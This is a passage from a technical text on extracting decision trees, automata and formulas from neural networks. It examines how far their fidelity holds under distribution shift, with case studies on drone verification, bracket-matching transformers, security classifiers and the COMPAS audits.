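All these probabilities are averages over random starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal state that their guarantees don't cover drones that start in a cluster, near the boundary or in positions chosen to cause trouble, and that safety could differ in those cases.

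The paper's description of the starting positions is incomplete. According to the paper, the software places each drone uniformly at random on the grid. If it did so independently for each drone, two of the five would start in the same cell in about 2.5% of runs, and two would start less than the minimum two cells apart in roughly a fifth of runs. PRISM's results are only 0.3% for collisions and 2.8% for separation violations. The software presumably keeps the drones apart at the start, but anyone who relies on the results would need to know how.

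Users can rerun PRISM with their own distribution of starting positions without extracting new trees. This gives new results for the model, but the 97.9% fidelity and the neighbours' recorded movements still come from the old distribution. The engineers would also need to run new simulations to get results for the networks.

Farooq and Iqbal propose making the bounds conservative by replacing each estimated probability with an interval that allows for sampling error. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains that the tool can then compute the highest probability an event can have for any values within those intervals. The researchers expect the intervals to be 0.03 to 0.05 wide and the collision bound to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still under the threshold.

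This looks optimistic. They would use 99% intervals, with a median of 87 samples for each combination of region, neighbours and distance. With the method they name, even an event that never occurs in 87 samples gets an interval 0.059 wide, and more frequent events get wider ones. The intervals must also all be correct at once, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024) and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) require in similar models. The runs visited 44 combinations, and that many 99% intervals are guaranteed to all be correct only 56% of the time. For 99% joint confidence, the narrowest interval at 87 samples would be about 0.10 wide. A collision bound based on such intervals might well exceed 1%.

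Wider intervals would still account only for sampling error. Each combination covers many situations, and a drone that rarely turns left on average may always do so in one of them. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest contracts between drones, for example that a drone sends an "avoid" message with a probability of at least 0.9 when another drone is within three cells. Someone would have to prove that the networks satisfy these contracts. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* avoids the trees by querying the networks while building the model. However, this 2025 method requires agents that take turns and observe the full state, and these drones don't.

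### If the trees flew the drones

If the trees controlled the drones, the proof would no longer depend on their 2.1% disagreement with the networks or on the bound (4.2 or 21). The model would not need random actions at the leaves, because a tree always takes the action at its leaf. Farooq and Iqbal already checked this case. Without random actions, the collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%, boundary violations fall from 2.1% to 1.9%, and all five safety properties still hold.

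Modelling a drone's neighbours would still be difficult, but less so, because a known tree would control each neighbour. Engineers could in principle put the whole team into the model and estimate nothing, but the researchers managed a joint model only for three drones. For a larger team, they would have to record the neighbours' movements again with the trees in control, and the result would still be an estimate.

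The trees also replace only the part of each network that chooses moves, and the drones still need messages to send. Farooq and Iqbal's *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) describes the earlier system that this one builds on, in which a trained encoder network turns each agent's observations into a message. Engineers would need either to keep such an encoder and show that the model represents its messages correctly, or to extract a program for the messages too.

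Deploying the trees in place of the networks would probably lower performance somewhat. The model captures all targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the networks, and removing the random actions changes the model's results for progress by less than 0.3 points. The paper reports no runs with the trees in control, which would be the obvious next test. The advantage of deploying the trees is that engineers could correct a bad decision by editing a tree and then run PRISM again. Real drones would still need a model with wind, momentum and faulty sensors, which the grid lacks.

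## Testing agreement outside the training distribution

Farooq and Iqbal measured the fidelity of their trees on runs with random starting positions, so the figure may be much lower for drones that start in a cluster. Every fidelity figure has this weakness, because the inputs a system receives in use rarely follow the same distribution as the test cases.

### Why familiar inputs are not enough

Engineers usually extract a program using inputs similar to the network's training data. This keeps the program's outputs close to the network's where examples are plentiful, but nothing makes the two agree on inputs far from any example. On those inputs, the network's output depends on its architecture and chance details of its training, while the program's output depends on what kind of program it is.

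Suppose a network learns to output x for every input x between 0 and 1, and engineers copy it with a decision tree whose ten leaves output 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Between 0 and 1, the two never differ by more than 0.05. Beyond 1, a ReLU network typically continues in a straight line, while the tree repeats the output of its last leaf. At x = 3, the network would then output 3 and the tree 0.95, a difference that no test between 0 and 1 would reveal.

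Extracted programs have the same problem as circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a language model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can give the full model's output on one input and still compute a vastly different function. A program that follows the network's internal steps should be more likely to agree with it on new inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls following the internal steps explanatory faithfulness and distinguishes it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs and is the only kind that fidelity measures.

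### How a change in the inputs multiplies disagreement

Suppose the earlier braking tree, with its fidelity of 99.99%, disagrees with the network whenever there is ice and only then, which happens in one training situation in 10,000. If the manufacturer sells the car in a cold country where one braking situation in five involves ice, the tree and the network will disagree 20% of the time, although neither has changed. The original tests would probably not have revealed this, because a random sample of 3,000 training inputs has a 74% chance of containing no ice.

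To put this in general terms, let p(x) be the probability of input x in the training distribution and q(x) its probability in service. Let d(x) be 1 if the program and the network disagree on x and 0 if they agree. Then

disagreement in training = Σ p(x) d(x)

disagreement in service = Σ q(x) d(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × d(x).

Each disagreement counts in proportion to the ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common the input is in service than in training. If this ratio never exceeds some number W, disagreement in service is at most W times disagreement in training. For ice, W is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000, so disagreement in service is at most 2,000 × 0.01% = 20%. This assumes that icy situations in service resemble those in training, so the ratio is the same for all of them. The bound is exact here because every disagreement involves ice. If the same number of disagreements were spread evenly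 over all conditions, the rate in service would still be 0.01%.

Ordinary fidelity tests are nearly useless when W is large. If W is 2,000, the 0.1% limit from 3,000 tests without a disagreement becomes 200%, which rules nothing out. To get a limit of 1% in service, engineers would need to test 600,000 training inputs without finding a disagreement. If they drew their tests from the conditions in service, 300 without a disagreement would be enough.

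When the training distribution doesn't cover a region, p(x) is zero there, so the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Suppose 3% of journeys in service involve towing a trailer, but no journey in the training data did. Even if the program matches the network perfectly on the training distribution, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the trailer journeys, which could add up to 3 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate.

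If a manufacturer proves that the tree always brakes in time and finds that the network agrees with the tree on 99.99% of training inputs, the manufacturer can claim that the network fails on at most 0.01% of those inputs. In the cold country, the same evidence doesn't rule out failures in up to 20% of braking situations.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar brackets

Explanations that look nearly perfect on familiar inputs sometimes fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, simplified them with methods researchers often use to interpret networks, and compared the simplified versions with the originals on several kinds of new input.

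The transformers learned to continue strings of nested brackets. They had two layers with one attention head each, and trained on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers scored them on whether they predicted the right closing bracket when its opening partner was at least ten positions back. Each test set had 20,000 strings:

- Familiar structures have the same pattern of opening and closing as a training string, but with different kinds of bracket. If ([])[] was in the training set, {()}[] could be in this one.
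- Unfamiliar structures have new patterns, but no deeper nesting than in training.
- Deeper strings come from a language that allows nesting up to 20 deep.

The original networks were perfect or nearly perfect on familiar and unfamiliar structures, and about 75% accurate on deeper strings. They seem to work much like an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer calculates how deeply nested each position is, and the head in the second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current position's query.

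Friedman and colleagues simplified this second head in three ways:

1. Dimension reduction keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and discards the rest. The researchers found these directions from 1,000 training strings with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for this purpose.
2. Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group. Researchers use the same step to extract automata from recurrent networks.
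3. One-hot attention gives all of the head's attention to the best-matching position, where the original spreads some of it over others. This change requires no data.

Anyone can run the results on new inputs and compare them with the network, as with an extracted program, although they are not short programs. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the reduced version made the same predictions as the network on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the network was still almost perfect, but the reduced version often gave different answers. Clustering had the same effect. An engineer who judged the network by either version would underestimate how accurate it is on new strings.

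One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It matched the network closely on everything except deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On some deep strings, the original head gives the most attention to the right bracket but so much to other brackets that the final prediction is wrong. One-hot attention puts all the attention on the right bracket in these cases, so it doesn't reproduce the network's error.

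A version reduced to eight dimensions failed on many strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original network handled correctly. At shallower depths, the two made similar mistakes, such as choosing a bracket two levels too high or too low. The keys and queries strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even, and the reduced version keeps this information but loses some of the detail that separates, say, depth 9 from depth 11. The network may also use extra directions for great depths. The reduction would discard these because they would not show up in strings nested at most ten deep.

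Either kind of error can undermine a safety claim about the network. A reviewer who relies on the one-hot version to show that the network will be reliable on deeper inputs may expect it to succeed where it fails. A simplified version that understates the network is the greater risk when the claim is that a network lacks some dangerous ability in new situations. Measurements on familiar structures did not show which way each version would err.

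"Out of distribution" is a slightly misleading name for the unfamiliar structures, because so many bracket patterns are possible that almost every new string from the training distribution also has an unfamiliar one. Friedman and colleagues tested such strings too, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unfamiliar structures. The familiar set is the unusual one, since its longest string is only 30 long, while training strings could be as long as 512. Measuring fidelity properly, on new strings from the training distribution, would therefore have revealed much of the drop. The results for deeper strings are better evidence about a change of distribution.

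### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers, which had four layers of four attention heads each and predicted the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

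Agreement was higher on Java than on the other languages in all three trained networks. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was small for spaces and keywords, which the networks can often predict from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names.

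One attention head mattered far more than the others for repeated words. It appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. When the researchers kept 16 of the head's 64 dimensions, the simplified network agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in a language outside the training data. An account of this head based on Java would therefore miss part of how the network copies names in other languages. Agreement was also lower overall where the original network was wrong, so the simplified versions explained its mistakes least reliably.

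The gap does not always appear. In another task, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. The simplified versions were as faithful as before on new combinations with the verb "jump", but slightly less faithful on examples longer than those in training. All these networks are small, and the researchers changed only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps. An extracted program usually simplifies much more than one head, so its gap may be larger than these results suggest.

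### When fidelity stays the same and accuracy does not

In the bracket experiment, fidelity fell as the inputs changed, but a steady fidelity figure can also mislead. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows this with data on California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of homes by income, fitted a linear formula to its predictions, and tested both on the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes and the 10% with the highest.

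House prices are continuous, so fidelity here is not the share of matching outputs. Eshbaugh uses the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the formula reproduces, known as R²:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between formula and network) / (variance of the network's predictions).

The table gives typical errors against the true prices. Some of the formula's errors follow from the differences that he reports.

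| Homes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the highest incomes, fidelity is about the same as in the middle group, but the network's error is 79% larger. The formula's error is only 17% larger, which makes it the better predictor here, although it was the worse one in the middle group. An engineer who monitored only fidelity would miss the network's loss of accuracy. Fidelity can therefore be evidence of how the network behaves, but not that its predictions are still accurate enough.

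For the lowest incomes, the network is almost as accurate as before, but the formula no longer describes it well. An engineer who monitored only the network's accuracy would see no reason to stop trusting the formula as an explanation. If the formula were used to argue that the network treats poorer households fairly, the argument would fail for those households.

Eshbaugh attributes the low figure to the network being highly nonlinear in this group. That may be right, but R² also falls when the network's predictions vary less. If the formula typically differs from the network by 0.3, R² is 0.64 when the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.5, but 0.27 when it is 0.35. Prices may well vary less among poorer homes, so a comparison across groups should also report the size of the differences between the formula and the network.

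His figures for medical insurance costs show the risk of choosing a replacement by fidelity. A linear formula fitted to a network reached a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, while one fitted directly to the costs explained 78%.

### A formula that predicted better than its network

An extracted program can also perform much better on unfamiliar data than the network it came from. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a simulation of the universe. The simulation contains 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task is to predict each halo's overdensity, which is how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours.

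The researchers used a graph network, which computes a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and uses the total for its prediction. They then searched for short formulas that reproduce these internal steps, and arrived at

overdensity = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇).

M is the mass of the halo, Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbour, rⱼ is that neighbour's distance, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. Heavy, nearby neighbours raise the prediction most, which makes physical sense.

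To test the formula on unfamiliar data, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. They fitted its constants to the remaining data, then tested the network and the formula on the halos they had removed. The average errors were:

| System | Halos used for training | Halos with overdensity above 1 |
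|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled on dense halos, while the formula's rose by a tenth. The formula is therefore the better system to deploy if dense halos make up more than about 25% of those it will see in use. With a share s of dense halos, the network's average error is 0.0634 + 0.0786s and the formula's is 0.0811 + 0.0081s, and the two are equal when s is about 25%. This estimate slightly favours the network, because its error on new halos of the familiar kind is probably a little higher than on the ones it trained on.

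The formula fails as an account of the network on dense halos. The network's average error there is 0.142, which is 0.053 higher than the formula's, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. The researchers did not report how closely the two agreed, so we can infer only this minimum. Testing the formula can therefore lead to false conclusions about the network. For example, the formula's average error is below 0.1 for both groups of halos, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network's is too, since its error on dense halos is above 0.1.

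Cranmer and colleagues did not intend the formula as a pure copy of the network, and they fitted its constants to the simulation rather than to the network's outputs. This is reasonable for a replacement but weakens the formula's link to the network. The result also comes from a single simulation, with the halos divided in only one way. Physics may be unusually well suited to short formulas. *DiPRL* (2026), which trains controllers in the form of short programs, notes that such programs can also fail outside their training distribution.

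The formula may still not describe the real structure of dark matter. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model can predict perfectly and have a perfectly faithful explanation even when the model's structure differs from that of the phenomenon.

### Recent attempts to keep explanations faithful

The obvious remedy is to fit the explanation to the new inputs as well. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tried this with feature dictionaries, which describe the activations inside a language model as combinations of a few learned features. Engineers fit these dictionaries to familiar data much as they fit extracted programs. When the inputs change, the model uses different directions in its activation space, and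 the old dictionary no longer covers them well. In a small network where the researchers could control the size of the change, the dictionary's error grew steadily as the change got larger.

One repair rotates the dictionary of features towards the directions the model uses on the new inputs, then refits it. This takes about 2,000 activations from the new inputs and less than three seconds for models of modest size. The repair was tested on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to make models invent facts. Faithfulness was measured by switching off the features the dictionary identified as most important and recording how much the model's prediction weakened. For the small model GPT-2, this score rose from 0.737 to 0.963 with one kind of dictionary on the prompts designed to make models invent facts.

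In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict the word "American". According to the old dictionary, the three features examined pushed the model away from words for nationalities on balance, but according to the adapted dictionary they pushed it towards them. A reviewer who relied on the old dictionary would have got the direction of the effect wrong. However, Lim and colleagues' method needs inputs from the new distribution to repair a dictionary, so it does not protect a claim against changes that nobody foresaw.

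*ShapShift* (2026) uses extracted trees to explain why a network's average prediction changes when it moves from one population to another. The average may rise because more inputs reach the leaves with high predictions, which the tree can show, or because the network's average output within a leaf rises, which the tree can't explain. With trees fitted in the usual way, the unexplained part was often too large for the trees to be useful. *ShapShift* therefore grows the tree on data from both populations and chooses tests that keep the network's average output within each leaf as similar as possible between the two.

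Engineers also need a reliable way to choose between candidate explanations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the usual score for circuits. This score measures how close the output probabilities stay to the full model's when the signals outside the circuit are replaced, for instance with signals from other prompts. The paper compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on separate test prompts.

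The replaced signals are also a kind of unfamiliar input for the remaining parts of the circuit. Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, and this corrected the ranking in 96. Their test prompts were the same kind as the scoring prompts, so these errors arose even without a change in the kind of input the model received. A reviewer should not assume that the best-scoring explanation agrees best with the deployed network.

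### Building tests for the conditions in service

Before claiming that a program and a network agree in service, engineers should first list how service will differ from training. For the braking controller, the list might include ice, worn tyres, a trailer, a dirty sensor and a new model of sensor. Accident reports and people who know the job are better sources than the training data, which cannot contain conditions that nobody recorded.

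They then need a separate set of tests for each condition, because an average over all conditions would hide a problem in a rare one. It also helps to vary the severity of each condition, as Friedman and colleagues did with nesting depth and Huang and colleagues did by testing their transformers on strings up to three times the training length. They should record accuracy as well as fidelity, since Eshbaugh's results show that either can change without the other.

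Random tests within each condition will still miss rare disagreements, so engineers should also search for them. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes how to find the largest difference between a model and a trusted reference model. The search covers a "certification set" of all the inputs the model might conceivably receive, including very unlikely ones, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The result stays the same if some of these inputs become more or less common.

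For two trees with simple tests, the search is exact because it only has to compare the outputs of each pair of overlapping leaves. A tree with 50 leaves and one with 100 need at most 5,000 comparisons. For a neural network, Wei and colleagues offer only a general-purpose search, which tries inputs and concentrates on the most promising regions. This search can miss disagreements, so it does not replace a proof such as a uniform error bound.

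One example from Wei and colleagues compares a decision tree for mortgage applications with a newer model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The search found that the new model's approval probabilities exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had asked for preapproval and whose debts were more than 52% of their income. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree there. In another group, the tree gave every applicant the same 65.2% probability of approval, while the new model gave much lower probabilities to those with low incomes and large loans. The new model might be right in that case, so a large difference is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the new model is wrong.

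If the network stays in service, engineers can add the disagreements they find to the extraction data, extract the program again and measure its fidelity on fresh random inputs.

Finally, the claim should cover only the tested conditions. The following figures for the braking controller are invented. A disagreement means that the two brake commands differ by more than a chosen tolerance, and each limit is at 95% confidence.

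| Condition | Share of braking in service | Tests, all without a disagreement | Limit on disagreement | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 70% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Wet road | 20% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Ice | 8% | 300 | 1% | 0.08% |
| Conditions without tests | 2% | 0 | 100% | 2% |

The total is 2.17%, and the chance that all three measured limits are correct is at least 85%. Nearly all of the total comes from the conditions without tests, so ten times as many tests on ice would lower the total only to about 2.1%. The engineers can test the missing conditions or restrict the claim to dry, wet and icy roads, where the network and the program disagree in at most about 0.17% of braking situations. If the car later goes on sale in a colder country, they can keep the limit for each road condition and change only the shares, as long as the ice there is like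 the ice in their tests.

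## Auditing a deployed network through an extracted program

An auditor can often work with a program that only roughly matches the network, because the auditor uses it just to choose which inputs to try on the network itself. An engineer who relies on the program as a description of the network needs a closer match.

### The procedure

The heart-disease tree from Craven's thesis counts fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl towards health. A physician can find out in six steps whether the network does the same:

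1. Extract a tree from the network's own diagnoses, not from the correct ones, so that the tree keeps as many of the network's mistakes as possible.
2. Read the tree and mark any test that looks medically odd.
3. Turn the suspicion into a prediction about the network, such as "if a patient's blood sugar rises above 120 and nothing else changes, the network may switch from 'disease' to 'okay'".
4. Construct inputs that would show it. Take patients with normal blood sugar and copy each record, changing only that entry. The best candidates are patients whom the tree diagnoses with disease and who meet exactly three of the ten conditions in its first test, because a fourth condition switches the tree's answer to "okay".
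5. Run the network on both versions of each record.
6. Report only what the network did, for example that it switched its diagnosis for 12 of 40 patients (an invented figure).

Like a replayed counterexample, the result in step 6 is correct even if the tree is a poor copy of the network. If the network keeps its diagnosis for every patient, the auditor has no fault to report, however odd the tree looks. Unlike replay, an audit doesn't need a property written in advance, so it can uncover faults that nobody thought to describe.

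### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav automated much of this for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. Their method, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, builds on L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string should be accepted, which the researchers answer by running the network on it. The second is whether the proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. The researchers probably can't answer the second question exactly, so they search for a difference using the simplified map of the network's internal states described earlier.

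One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The extraction then found seven strings on which the network disagreed with the automaton extracted so far, taking at most about eight seconds to find each one. The automaton was wrong on four of them. The network was wrong on the other three (25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net), which it accepted as addresses although they contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no disagreements in 400 seconds. The test set had not revealed the network's errors because it came from the same generator as the training set, and that generator made most of its non-addresses by altering a few characters of valid addresses.

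The automaton was almost useless as an explanation. After 178 seconds it had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings only slightly more often than chance, and the extraction ran out of time soon afterwards. The three errors are still real, because the researchers confirmed each one on the network.

Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets among other letters and made no errors on about 44,600 training strings. The extraction found ten disagreements between the network and the automaton, and typically added one more level of nesting to the automaton after each. The ninth disagreement was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found only two disagreements, both on short strings, and no errors by the network.

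Exact rules define both languages, so the researchers could recognise an error immediately. But an auditor of a medical network would need a physician to judge whether a surprising diagnosis is wrong.

### Shortcuts in network-security classifiers

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, audited published classifiers that detect attacks or sort internet traffic. Their tool, Trustee, repeatedly fits a decision tree to a random sample of the model's decisions, usually 30%, and adds the cases the tree got wrong to the data for later rounds. After about 50 rounds, it takes the tree with the highest fidelity and keeps only the branches that handle the most inputs. It repeats this whole process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others, because a single run can produce an unrepresentative tree. In a test with 50 runs, a few trees agreed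 with the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

One of the classifiers was a neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of each session to separate traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee extracted a tree with three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The tree matched every decision the network made on the test data.

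When Jacobs and colleagues looked up what these bytes meant, they found a flaw in the data. All the ordinary recordings began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17, in most VPN recordings, but in the others it was part of the hardware address of a computer that the data's creators had used, so the tree could separate the classes without any information about VPNs.

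The researchers then tested whether the network relied on those three bytes. They overwrote them in the VPN recordings with values typical of ordinary traffic, which would have made the tree misclassify every VPN recording. The network did as well as before, so they altered longer stretches of bytes. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

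| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree matched the network perfectly but was wrong about which bytes the network needed. The audit supports the broader finding that the network depends heavily on the first 128 bytes, which are largely headers. When those bytes were altered, the network's average recall fell to 0.555, where random guessing would score 0.5. Some of this drop may have occurred because randomly altered headers are unlike anything in the training data.

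Another case concerns Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server send back part of its memory. The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, rather than a network. The full extracted tree had 899 nodes, so the researchers kept only its three largest branches. The reduced tree identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest packet. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the training data had never closed the connection.

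The researchers therefore generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection as soon as the data had leaked, and the forest missed all of them. The leaked packets were about as large as before, so the extracted tree's first test should have caught these attacks. Fidelity in this case was reported as 0.99, yet an auditor who had read only the tree might have concluded that the forest detected Heartbleed from suspiciously large replies, which is a sensible method.

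Kitsune, a set of small neural networks, scores how abnormal network traffic is. During an attack by infected household devices, a decision tree with three branches reproduced 94% of the variation in Kitsune's scores. The tree relied mainly on the number of packets. When Jacobs and colleagues spread part of the attack over time, the scores fell into the range for normal traffic.

They found or suspected problems in all seven models they examined. They chose models with public code and data, and warn that these do not represent the whole field.

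### A suspicion reported as a finding: COMPAS

COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe, predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is not a neural network, but Northpointe keeps the calculation secret, so outsiders can't read it either. The score runs from 1 to 10 and draws on 137 questions. Race is not one of them, as the American news organisation ProPublica noted in its 2016 report on the score.

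ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. This simple model adds up a weight for each factor and converts the total into the probability of getting a medium or high score. The factors are race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was charged with a new offence within two years. Being black had a weight of 0.477. ProPublica told its readers that the test had "isolated the effect of race" and that black defendants were 45% more likely to be predicted to commit another crime.

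Even within this model, the 45% applies only to men aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who face a felony charge and do not reoffend. In this group, the probability of a higher score is 17.9% for white men and 25.9% for black men. With five earlier offences, the probabilities are 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative difference of 26%.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, raises a more serious objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A model can reproduce a score almost perfectly while using different features. For example, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate a score computed without it. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models in the first place.

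Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS treats age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the underlying score is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as criminal history. If that is right, the lowest scores at each age should belong to people who have just been arrested for the first time and have no other risk factors, and these scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the lowest scores fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve from the scores, the researchers found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race beyond its links with age and criminal history.

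ProPublica's defenders have several good replies. Rudin and colleagues write that its analysis assumed a linear effect of age, but the published model uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The bands are still crude because they treat defendants of 26 and 44 alike, although on the reconstructed curve the score falls more between those ages than between 44 and 70. Rudin and colleagues also acknowledge that the reconstruction depends on assumptions only the designers of COMPAS could check.

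ProPublica's best-known result compares the scores directly with reoffending, without a fitted model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants with medium or high scores, similar shares of both groups reoffended (63% of black and 59% of white defendants). Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, and people still disagree about whether unequal error rates make a score unfair. Rudin and colleagues argue that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by ProPublica's measure.

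In terms of the six steps, the error rates describe what the score did. The claim to have isolated the effect of race is a suspicion from step 3, since ProPublica couldn't run COMPAS on its own inputs. With access, it could have settled part of the question quickly. Race isn't an input, so two defendants with identical answers get the same score whatever their race. Auditors could then have investigated whether other answers, such as those about work or family, stand in for race.

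### Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) designed an audit for cases where the auditor has a set of past scores but can't run the system. They fit two readable models to the same people and features. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what happened, such as a new arrest. In both models, each feature adds an amount that the auditor can read off a curve. The auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's to see where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify. Confidence intervals help separate real differences from noise.

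The researchers first tried the method on scores with known inputs. One formula estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon by adding 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave all the other features a weight of zero. For a score used by the Chicago police, the researchers supplied 16 features, and the mimic model gave weight only to the eight that the police say they use. The outcome model also used some of the other eight, so a model fitted only to outcomes would have misidentified the score's inputs.

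For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on the number of earlier offences. The mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes justified. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to 18- and 19-year-olds. Tan and colleagues do not conclude that COMPAS uses race. They list several possible reasons for such differences, including a lack of data on some groups. Only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, and 0.5% were over 70.

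The data may also lack information that COMPAS uses, and the researchers tested for this. Suppose COMPAS uses an answer about employment that helps to predict new arrests but isn't in the data. The mimic model will then mispredict some people's scores, and the outcome model will tend to mispredict whether the same people are arrested again, so the two models' errors should be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and at most 0.03 for three other scores. The mimic model's typical error was also about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and neither a more complex model nor data on 3,000 more people reduced it much. Rudin and colleagues' inventory supports this explanation, because the public data contain none of the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about drug use.

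This makes the mimic model's curves for COMPAS unreliable. For example, the mimic model gives 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas in Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction the contribution of age is highest for the youngest defendants. The two reconstructions contradict each other despite using largely the same public data, and nobody outside the company can run COMPAS to find out which is right. *Distill-and-Compare* still has the more careful design, because it tested its method on known scores and also checked whether the data lacked information that COMPAS uses.

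### Behaviour too rare to copy

An audit of this kind starts from something visible in the program, so it gives no warning of behaviour that the program leaves out. Extraction tends to leave out rare behaviour even when the data contain examples of it. Many methods for fitting readable models look for the program that minimises

(share of examples it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the program),

where λ sets how much each extra rule or branch counts against the program. Rudin gives this formula for models fitted to real outcomes, but it works equally well with a network's outputs as the labels. An extra branch is then worth including only if it reduces disagreement with the network by more than λ. At λ = 0.01, the best program ignores anything the network does on fewer than 1% of inputs. If it takes three extra branches to describe the behaviour, the threshold is 3%.

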